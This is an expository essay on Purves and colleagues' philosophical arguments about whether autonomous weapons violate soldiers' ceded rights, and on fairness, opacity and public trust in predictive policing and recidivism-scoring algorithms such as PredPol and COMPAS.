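Purves and his coauthors use the police to explain what it means to cede a right. Everyone has a duty to help protect other people's rights, and supporting a just police force is one way to do so. The police could not do their work if every suspect kept an unqualified right against arrest, so Purves and his coauthors model people as ceding that right to officers who follow due process. The officers thereby gain a liberty-right, or permission, to arrest them. A tourist cedes the same right to foreign police, because the duty to protect people's rights also applies abroad.

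Armies protect people's rights too, so in war this duty extends even to the enemy's army, provided that its state is basically just. A volunteer gives up his right not to be attacked by enemy soldiers who follow the rules of war, and they give up the same right with respect to him, so he is free to defend himself and his country. The authors claim only that these terms are part of the role he accepted when he enlisted, since he never expressly agreed to them. He has not waived his right to life altogether, because then anybody could kill him without wronging him. An enemy civilian who shot him would normally still wrong him, and so would a soldier who made him suffer needlessly.

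### Why a machine cannot hold the permission

Skerker and colleagues hold that if an enemy officer sends an AWS into the field and it shoots the volunteer, the officer violates the volunteer's rights. The holder of a permission to kill may choose whether to use it. They infer that only a duty-bearer, an agent that can understand moral duties and is subject to them, can have such a permission.

Being a duty-bearer takes more than keeping the rules. A comatose patient violates nobody's rights, and a small boy may refrain from hitting his brother only because he fears punishment. A mature person understands why the rule is there. She can also choose not to exercise a right, like a landlord who delays evicting a tenant whose rent is late because of serious illness. For someone who kills, this maturity includes understanding the value of human life, which Skerker and colleagues think people learn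 from their own lives. People know that they will die. They have projects that they chose over others, worked for and sometimes failed at, and they come to see that other people's lives are as full as their own. A machine with no projects and no sense of its own death lacks the experience needed to reach this understanding. Even a sociopath has more to draw on, because he values his own life.

The authors grant that the machine could recognise surrender, obey the laws of war and act just as a morally responsible agent would. They think it would still lack feeling, mostly because they find it "incredible" that a machine could value its own existence. That is reasonable for the weapons armies are likely to build soon, but it is a weak argument about every possible machine. Valuing one's own life may also be less necessary for understanding the value of other people's lives than they suggest.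 A soldier who has stopped caring whether he lives may still understand perfectly well what he takes from the man he kills. They could answer that he remembers caring. But then he needs to know what it is like to value a life, and it is an open question whether that knowledge requires first-hand experience.

The officer, unlike her machine, is a duty-bearer to whom the volunteer has ceded his right, so one might think she could use her permission by sending the machine. Skerker and colleagues compare her to a tax accountant. A client who lets an accountant see her financial documents has not allowed him to send them to another firm. Nor can an executive in a negotiation hand over his authority to his seven-year-old daughter. The daughter resembles the machine more closely than the other firm does, because the firm could have held the permission but never received it. But the accountant may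 presumably run the client's figures through a program on his computer, and nobody thinks the program needs the client's permission. Defenders of AWS will say that the officer is like the accountant who uses software.

Purves and his co-authors also compare the machine with an army of trained dogs, of children, or of sociopaths who enjoy killing. They say that an officer who sent any of these against the volunteer would wrong him, because he cannot have ceded his right to them. Most people will agree that the officer would be acting wrongly, but there are other explanations for why. Sending children into battle wrongs the children, and dogs might maul a man who was trying to surrender. A fairer test would use dogs that attack only armed enemies and stop at once when they surrender, and it is less obvious that an officer who sent those dogs would be acting wrongly. When a police handler sets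 a dog on an armed robber, we usually think that the handler used force and ask whether it was too much, not whether the robber had ceded any right to the dog.

### From motives to capacities

The 2020 argument avoids the earlier difficulty about soldiers' bad motives because it requires only the capacity to act for moral reasons. The volunteer has ceded his right even to a sniper who shoots him out of hatred, since the sniper is still a duty-bearer. He has ceded nothing to the machine, however badly human soldiers behave.

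But the change has a drawback. On the 2020 account, the racist soldier of the 2015 paper does not violate his victims' right against attack as long as he follows the rules, while a machine that killed the same people without malice would violate that right. An enemy soldier might reasonably prefer to face the machine. The account also has the odd implication that, if a sociopath cannot bear duties, one whom an army fails to screen out violates the rights of everyone he shoots in battle, even if he behaves exactly like the soldier next to him.

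Skerker and colleagues use their argument to repair the older objections. Sparrow's objection that autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap seemed to fail if the machine never did wrong. They reply that if nobody can answer for the volunteer's death, then whatever killed him was not a duty-bearer, and so his death violated his rights even if the machine followed every rule. But they also say that a wounded volunteer could rationally resent the officer who deployed the machine. He would then have someone to blame, which suggests that the wrong lies in her decision and that there may be no responsibility gap.

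They repair the objection about respect in a similar way. An accurate machine does seem respectful of the enemy in one sense, since it gives him a better assurance that he will be spared if he surrenders. But they argue that accuracy cannot make up for the lack of permission, writing that "All AWS targets are illegitimate targets."

If killing by machine violates the rights of enemy soldiers, Danaher's comparison between a soldier and a more accurate machine looks very different, because even the ninety-five attacks in every hundred that his machine gets right violate somebody's rights. Few people would consider a machine's shooting of an armed volunteer as serious as the shooting of a farmer, so these violations cannot all be equally serious. Skerker and colleagues do not say how serious it is to violate a soldier's rights in this way. They intend their objection to count against AWS even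 where using them would bring the best results, but they do not say whether it outweighs the lives that the machines might save.

### Whether the officer or the machine attacks

A referee for the *Journal of Applied Philosophy* raised a dilemma. If the weapon is too crude to follow the moral rules of war, it is a tool, and the officer kills the volunteer with it as she might with a rifle. If it can follow those rules, which include weighing civilian deaths against military gains, then it seems to appreciate the value of life, and the volunteer could cede his right to it after all.

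Skerker and colleagues grant the point about crude weapons, so their objection does not apply to such weapons, no matter how many farmers the weapons kill. For sophisticated weapons, they answer that following the rules takes several abilities, only some of which are part of moral agency. As in 2015, they point out that a machine with better information and faster reactions might break the rules less often than a soldier, even without moral understanding. They conclude that an officer could outsource the killing to such a machine although it is not a moral agent.

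The answer resolves half of the dilemma by explaining how a machine could follow the rules without being a moral agent, but it does not explain why the machine is more than a tool. A good missile guidance system also provides better information and faster reactions, yet the authors do not think that a guided missile attacks anyone on its own. They say that the "intermediate status" of an AWS prevents the officer from counting as the person who targets the volunteer, but they do not say at what point a tool acquires that status.

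In 2016 Jenkins and Purves called the distinction between AWS and accepted weapons illusory, at least as far as respect was concerned. In 2020, writing with Skerker, they relied on a version of it. They say that a missile officer on a submarine makes the targeting decision himself and can grapple with its weight, however far away his victims are, whereas an AWS selects its own targets. This difference is real, but one could also say that the officer who sends an AWS decides to attack any armed enemy in the field and leaves the machine to find them.

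Robillard's view supports this second description, since he thinks that an AWS only carries out conditional orders from its designers, who are therefore responsible for the deaths it causes. Skerker and colleagues reply that soldiers have a reciprocal relationship with the people who decide to use a weapon, not with those who design it. Otherwise a retired engineer would be a legitimate target for soldiers facing an aircraft he helped design thirty years earlier. The example is a good reason not to treat designers as parties to the arrangement between soldiers, but it does not refute Robillard's more basic claim that the machine makes no decisions. If he is right about that, the officer who chose to use the machine is the volunteer's attacker, and she is one of the people to whom the volunteer ceded his right.

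The account Purves and his co-authors give of why soldiers cede their rights raises a further doubt. They say soldiers do so partly because the arrangement benefits both sides, since each army can do its job and neither inflicts needless suffering. If machines were better than people at recognising surrender, soldiers on both sides might benefit from terms that let officers use the machines. Purves and his co-authors can reject such terms only by insisting that the machine itself would need the soldiers' permission.

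### Unjust wars and conscripts

All of this assumes the moral equality of combatants, which many philosophers reject. Jeff McMahan argued in *Killing in War* (2009) that a soldier who defends his country against an unjust invasion has done nothing to lose his right against attack. On that view, if the volunteer is a defender, the invaders violate his rights whether they send a sniper or a machine. If he is an invader, taking part in the invasion may make him liable to attack, and it is not obvious why that liability should depend on whether a person or a machine attacks him.

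Skerker and colleagues reply that states have no common authority to settle which side's cause is just, so a rule permitting only the just side to fight would be unworkable. This is a good argument about what the law should be, but McMahan's followers can accept it and still deny that the two sides have the same moral rights.

The authors also aim, more modestly, to explain why many people find the idea of robots killing human beings grotesque. They suggest that anyone who believes in the moral equality of combatants will feel this aversion, even if the belief is false. One of them, who has spent a career working with the US military, reports that service personnel overwhelmingly accept the doctrine for conventional adversaries. But they also disclose that one of them finds death by robot no worse than death by terrorist. If the doctrine is false, they may have explained the aversion correctly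 without giving anyone a reason to share it.

Their account covers only volunteers. They say that a more complex argument would show why conscripts have to accept the same terms, but they leave it aside. If a conscript has not ceded his right, a human sniper who kills him violates it too, so sending a machine does not add this wrong. If he has ceded it, the reason cannot be that he freely took on a soldier's role.

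The authors could perhaps appeal to the duty to support just institutions, which people have whether or not they enlist. They treat civilians as accepting the risk of unintended and proportionate harm from a foreign army, partly because of that duty and partly because civilians want their own army to be able to fight. (They add that a machine would wrong civilians too, since civilians can accept this risk only from duty-bearers.) But a civilian accepts only the risk that an attack on someone else will kill him. The conscript would have to permit enemy soldiers to aim at him, and it is hard to see why he should owe them that when his own government forced him into uniform.

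## Fairness and trust in policing and sentencing algorithms

In 2020, Purves and his co-authors used the police as an analogy to explain how soldiers cede rights to each other. By then he was already studying policing itself, and had given his first talk on the subject in May 2018 at Jenkins's university. From September 2019 to August 2023, he and Jenkins led a project on the ethics of predictive policing, with $509,946 from the US National Science Foundation. Since 2021, Purves has sat on the Police Advisory Council of Gainesville, where he teaches.

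Predictive policing is the use of algorithms to direct police work by forecasting where crime will occur or who will be involved. The question in the weapons papers was whether a machine can act for moral reasons. In policing, people still make the arrests and pass the sentences, so Purves asks instead how fairly they distribute the effects of policing, and whether citizens can trust institutions that rely on software few people understand.

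### How patrol software works

Most of this work concerns programs that forecast where crime will happen. PredPol, which the Los Angeles police used until 2020, relied on the type, location and time of past crimes to mark small boxes on a map where thefts of or from cars were most likely during an officer's shift. ResourceRouter, a similar product from SoundThinking, divides a city into squares 250 metres wide and estimates the risk in each square for every shift. *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management* (Einarsson, Oestmo and colleagues, 2024) describes how a 15-minute timer shows officers how long they have spent in a square, and how the program then blocks that square for a while so that they go elsewhere.

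These patrols can change the records used for the next forecast. Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same amount of drug dealing, but the police have made more drug arrests in one. A program trained on arrests sends more officers there, and they make more arrests, which seem to confirm the forecast. Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested this with drug-crime records from Oakland, California. HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* reports that the software would have sent officers almost exclusively to poorer, minority neighbourhoods, although public health data suggested that drug use was much more widespread.

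In *Fairness in Algorithmic Policing* (2022), Purves replies that many patrol programs don't use arrests at all. PredPol relied on crimes that the public reported, and car theft victims usually don't know the thief's race. Residents who distrust the police may report fewer crimes, so the software would send too few patrols to their streets. In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (2021), Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova likewise note that research on feedback loops has limited implications for programs trained on victims' reports. Purves concludes that critics would have to prove bias program by program, not that the software is free of bias. He therefore looks for an objection that would hold even if the forecasts were accurate.

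### Why an accurate forecast can be unfair

Purves draws on the debate about racial profiling. Even if the police could catch more offenders by stopping more Black drivers, many people think this would be unfair to innocent Black drivers, who would carry an unequal share of the burden of law enforcement. Accurate patrol software can have the same effect. If the areas it rates riskiest are mostly Black neighbourhoods, innocent residents there will meet the police more often than other people do, even if no officer is racist. Each meeting carries some risk of a mistaken search or arrest, or of being shot.

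The obvious reply is that the same residents gain the most when crime falls. Mathias Risse and Richard Zeckhauser argued that an unequal burden is not unfair to a group that benefits overall, and David Boonin made a similar point about Black Americans, who are disproportionately victims of crime. There is some evidence of both the benefit and the burden. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri 2023) found that police presence directed by an algorithm reduced serious property crime in a large US jurisdiction. Einarsson and colleagues report that Jabri also found disproportionate racial impacts in arrests, including those for lower-level offences.

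Purves answers with an idea from the philosopher Jonathan Parry. A man is riding in a lift while an attacker saws through the cable. A passer-by could save him by shooting the attacker, but the man is a committed pacifist and refuses. Shooting seems wrong because it is his life, and he is entitled to decide that nobody should kill to save it. Parry concludes that people can exclude their own good from the reasons that justify defending them. If five people are in the lift and only one accepts the rescue, the shooting may still be permissible, but only that person's life counts in its favour. If a rescue endangers innocent bystanders, excluding some of the benefits may leave too little to justify the danger.

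Purves treats policing as a defence of this kind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that extra patrols in a neighbourhood would prevent twenty burglaries a year but lead to ten mistaken searches, and that a burglary and a mistaken search are equally bad. The patrols seem worthwhile. But if the people who would have suffered twelve of those burglaries have validly refused the patrols, only the other eight burglaries count in favour of patrolling, and the ten searches outweigh them.

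A refusal has to be reasonable to count. A victim can't rule out a rescue because he dislikes the rescuer's race, and citizens normally have a duty to cooperate with effective policing. Purves gives three reasons why many Black Americans could still reasonably refuse. First, following Tommie Shelby, he says that people whom society denies a fair share of its benefits owe it less in return. Second, they have good historical and statistical grounds to distrust the police. Third, they have duties to their families. A grandmother who knows that young Black men are the most likely to be victims of police violence has a reason, as a grandmother, not to want more patrols on her grandson's street.

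These reasons show that refusal would be reasonable, but they don't show that many people have refused. Purves says that no survey had covered predictive policing, so he relies on polls about the police in general, which are mixed. Many Black Americans viewed the police unfavourably, but in a Gallup poll he cites, most wanted officers to spend at least as much time in their area as before.

It is also unclear whether the benefits count when residents have said nothing. In his introduction, Purves says that the benefits count only if members of the community endorse or consent to the practice. Later he excludes only the benefits to people who have validly refused. If most residents have never heard of the software, the first rule would exclude nearly all the benefits, while the second would exclude hardly any. Parry's case supports the second rule, since a rescuer may surely save an unconscious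 man who has expressed no view. And if residents who welcome the patrols also accept the risk of being searched by doing so, some of the burdens should be excluded too.

The practical requirements Purves derives are more modest. Police departments should tell residents how they use the software, involve them in decisions about strategy and seek their agreement, which they are more likely to get if they concentrate on serious crime. They should also prefer alternatives to enforcement where these would work about as well. If cars are repeatedly stolen from one car park, for example, the city could repair the lighting. In Atlantic City, civic organisations and the city government improved security in the places marked on the risk maps the police used. Such measures expose innocent people to less risk, so they are easier to justify where consent is hard to get.

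### Opaque software and public trust

Residents can hardly agree to a program that nobody can explain to them. A captain in Los Angeles told the sociologist Sarah Brayne that PredPol "involves a mathematical equation I know nothing about". Defendants face the same problem in court. A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis, who was convicted in 2013, to six years in prison after consulting COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Its method was a trade secret. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence.

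Purves and Jeremy Davis, a philosopher at the University of Georgia, begin *Public Trust, Institutional Legitimacy, and the Use of Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (2022) with his case. They call an algorithm opaque if people cannot easily find out what any one fact contributed to its result, or how officials used that result. An algorithm can be opaque because it is a trade secret, because most people can't read code, because it is too complex even for experts, as some machine-learning systems are, or because police departments don't disclose what they do with its forecasts.

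Purves and Davis adapt Karen Jones's account of trustworthiness to show why opacity matters even when the results are accurate and fair. On her view, a trustworthy person is competent and treats the fact that others are counting on her as a compelling reason to do what they need. A court or police force may be unable to treat anything as a reason, as Purves had said of autonomous weapons. Purves and Davis therefore look to an institution's design instead of its motives. On their account, an institution is trustworthy if it is competent and its rules, incentives and supervision reliably make its officials act as citizens count on them to. To be fully trustworthy, it must also give citizens adequate reason to believe that it meets these conditions.

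Opacity mainly undermines this last condition. If residents suspect that a forecast hides discrimination, a department that can't explain the forecast can't reassure them, even if the suspicion is false. Opacity may also reduce competence, because officials who defer to a program rely less on their own expertise and can't easily find its mistakes.

Purves and Davis then connect trustworthiness to legitimacy in two senses. Social scientists usually call an institution legitimate if people believe its authority is proper. Tom Tyler found that people who see the police and courts as legitimate are more likely to say they obey the law and ask the authorities for help. If trust falls, fewer witnesses come forward and the police solve fewer crimes, which lowers trust further. Philosophers more often mean that the institution really is justified in coercing people. Purves and Davis argue that on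 several theories this justification also depends on trustworthiness. For example, rational parties to a social contract would not hand power to a state they couldn't count on.

The argument about public belief needs evidence that opacity in particular causes people's distrust. In a survey that Purves and Davis cite, 61% of Black and 49% of white respondents thought that risk scores were unfair to people up for parole. Some of those respondents might also think a program was unfair if they fully understood how it worked.

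Purves has pointed out that judges are opaque too. He told the University of Florida (2021) that COMPAS is in some ways an improvement because "we don't know, really, what's going on in, say, a judge's head". In the fairness paper he adds that one can at least demand a justification from a human analyst. But a judge may also use a score to make a justification look stronger than it is. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large US criminal courts, found that they invoked scores selectively to legitimize punitive decisions in pretrial hearings. Publishing the code would not stop this, because it would not show how the judge used the score.

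Purves and Davis recommend regular outside audits, and laws that would either require all such software to be open to audit or bar public bodies from buying software that isn't. They also think an algorithm can build trust. In Charlotte, North Carolina, researchers and the police developed a model to predict which officers were at risk of a harmful incident with a member of the public. It gave about 12% more correct warnings than the department's existing system, and its developers explained which factors mattered. Purves has continued to work on the subject, and gave a talk called "What to Trust When We Trust AI" in Boulder in August 2024.

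### Whether a risk score should depend on race

An audit can show that a tool makes more mistakes about one group than another, but somebody still has to decide what to do about it. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as medium or high risk about twice as often as white defendants. In *Should Algorithms That Predict Recidivism Have Access to Race?*, Purves and Davis (2023) assume for the sake of argument that this gap is seriously unfair, though they note that others dispute this. They compare two ways of closing the gap, both of which require telling the tool each defendant's race.

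Suppose a tool rates a defendant as high risk if he scores 10 points or more. One remedy is to use separate thresholds, keeping 10 for white defendants and raising it to 12 for Black defendants. A white man and a Black man who both score 10 then get different ratings. Every white defendant, whatever his record, has a selfish reason to prefer the higher threshold.

The other remedy is to use a separate predictive model for each race, with the line for high risk at 10 for everyone. Suppose that unstable housing predicts reoffending only among white defendants, and leaving school early predicts it only among Black defendants. The model for white defendants therefore adds 2 points for unstable housing and nothing for leaving school early, while the model for Black defendants does the reverse. Carl and Dan are both white, and each has 8 points from other facts. Carl has no stable home but finished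 school, so he scores 10 and counts as high risk. The model for Black defendants would have given him 8. Dan has a stable home but left school early, so he scores 8, and the model for Black defendants would have given him 10. Carl would be better off if the tool treated him as Black, but Dan would be worse off.

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman has argued that US law probably forbids separate thresholds but may allow separate models. In her view, a racial classification counts as disparate treatment only if it affects people directly and relies on a generalisation about a racial group. She thinks separate models do neither, because race only determines which other facts the tool considers, and the generalisation is about how well those facts predict reoffending.

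Purves and Davis reject both points. The difference in Carl's rating is due entirely to his race, and it is hard to see how an effect could be more direct. If the effect counts as remote because race comes in at an early stage, a programmer could give everyone the same score first and adjust it for race at the end, with identical results. This change in order could hardly matter morally. Getting from "housing predicts reoffending among white defendants" to a conclusion about Carl also requires a claim such as "white defendants with unstable housing reoffend at this rate", which is a generalisation about members of a racial group.

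They still see a moral difference between the two remedies. Separate thresholds disadvantage every white defendant relative to Black defendants before anyone has looked at his record. Separate models need not do this, and if they are more accurate they can reduce mistaken high-risk ratings in both groups. But some pairs of models have the same fault as separate thresholds. In one of their own examples, the only difference is that a drug conviction adds two points for white defendants and one for Black defendants, so no white defendant would do worse on the other model and some would do better.

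Purves and Davis leave open whether the fault makes separate thresholds wrong. Raising the threshold for Black defendants leaves white defendants no worse off. The comparison with affirmative action fails because low-risk ratings, unlike jobs and university places, are not scarce, so one person's gain is not another's loss. The change might even help to repair past injustice. Purves and Davis suggest that if courts can choose, they should prefer separate models. But their comparison of the two approaches leaves out future victims. A higher threshold means releasing more people, some of whom will reoffend, and if Boonin is right about who suffers from crime, many of their victims will be Black.

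Purves has since turned to the definition of fairness. He presented "Against the Causal Account of Algorithmic Fairness" twice in 2024 and lists it as under review. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues sort causal accounts of fairness into two families, one of which limits the effect that traits like race may have on a decision. In their reply to Hellman, Purves and Davis also ask a causal question, whether Carl's rating would have been different if the tool had classified him as Black, but they use it to test whether an effect is direct, not whether the effect is fair.

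### Repairing patrol software or abandoning it

The project with Jenkins also produced advice on patrol software. It followed "Five ethical challenges facing data-driven policing" (2022), a survey of the field that Purves wrote with Davis, Schuyler Sturm and Juan Gilbert. In *A Machine Learning Evaluation Framework for Place-based Algorithmic Patrol Management* (2023), Purves and Jenkins write mainly for developers, but also for police departments and community advocates. They begin by saying that the core goal of policing is to prevent crime and disorder, ideally by deterrence. Their recommendations cover the choice of data and algorithms, how officers interact with the program, feedback loops and the ethics of the organisations involved.

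Einarsson and colleagues, including Purves and Jenkins, tested a technical remedy in a study published in *Criminal Justice Ethics* on 8 December 2025, according to Cal Poly. They tried to remove from ResourceRouter the features that both influence its forecasts and correlate with the racial or ethnic make-up of an area. They trained 24 models, each for one type of crime in one of four US cities, on data that included census figures. For each feature, they measured how much the model relied on it and how closely it tracked race. They removed the features that exceeded a limit on the two measures combined, then retrained the model and checked again, because the remaining features often substituted for those removed. They stopped when no feature exceeded the limit, when accuracy fell by more than 10%, or after five rounds. Altogether they did 2,804 training runs.

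They tested accuracy on the most recent six months of data. The score measures how often the model ranks a square and shift with a crime as riskier than one without. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The features they removed most often included poverty, household income and the share of rented homes. In all four cities, removing the features did not significantly change the score. They attribute this to redundancy, since a model with about 150 features could get much the same information from others.

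Two of the five authors work for SoundThinking, which sells the program. The team had also added census features to the normal model, entering some facts as both densities and percentages, to give the method more to remove. This probably made the features easier to replace than they would be in ordinary use.

A greater difficulty is that the study measured which features the model used, not whether patrols went to different places. The authors acknowledge that the revised model may have stayed accurate because it picks the same places. If it does, residents there see as many officers as before, and Purves's argument about unequal burdens applies just as strongly. An earlier method by George Mohler and colleagues did match patrols to each group's share of the population, but this made it less accurate. Einarsson and colleagues also doubt that every correlation with race is objectionable. They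 say that if crime reports are the best evidence of where crime happens, it would be a mistake to discard them only because they correlate with race.

Some critics would give up such systems altogether. Police abolitionists object to the institution that uses them, and other scholars have called for a moratorium. Route Fifty's *Criminal Justice Algorithms Still Discriminate* (2023) quotes the law professor Ngozi Okidegbe, who wants a radical rethinking in which marginalised communities help to build and oversee the algorithms. Without that, she says, nobody should call the tools a racial justice project. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, thinks the debate about making algorithms fair is misdirected, because their statistical properties have at best an unclear relationship to what happens to people. This criticism applies quite well to the debiasing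 study.

Purves has answered such calls in several ways. In the fairness paper he sets abolitionism aside and assumes that a legitimate state may have a police force. *Criminal justice algorithms*, a popular article by Purves and Davis (2022), discusses a tool that helps decide which federal prisoners can earn early release. The tool underestimated reoffending by Native American men by 12% to 15% relative to white inmates, and overestimated it for some other groups. In the version republished by the Mississippi Free Press, Purves and Davis call it tempting to conclude that the Justice Department should abandon the tool, but reply that data scientists have developed ways to reduce such bias, including giving the tool access to race.

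Purves and Jenkins say that their recommendations for patrol software are compatible with a moratorium, but that the technology "is here to stay" and its users need guidance in the meantime. That is a prediction, not a moral defence, and Los Angeles had already dropped PredPol. Purves and Jenkins also concede that adopting the software may be wrong if developers and police departments cannot meet the standards. Where there is no regulation, they leave it to developers, police departments and community representatives to apply those standards, and the developers and departments have an interest in finding that they have met them.
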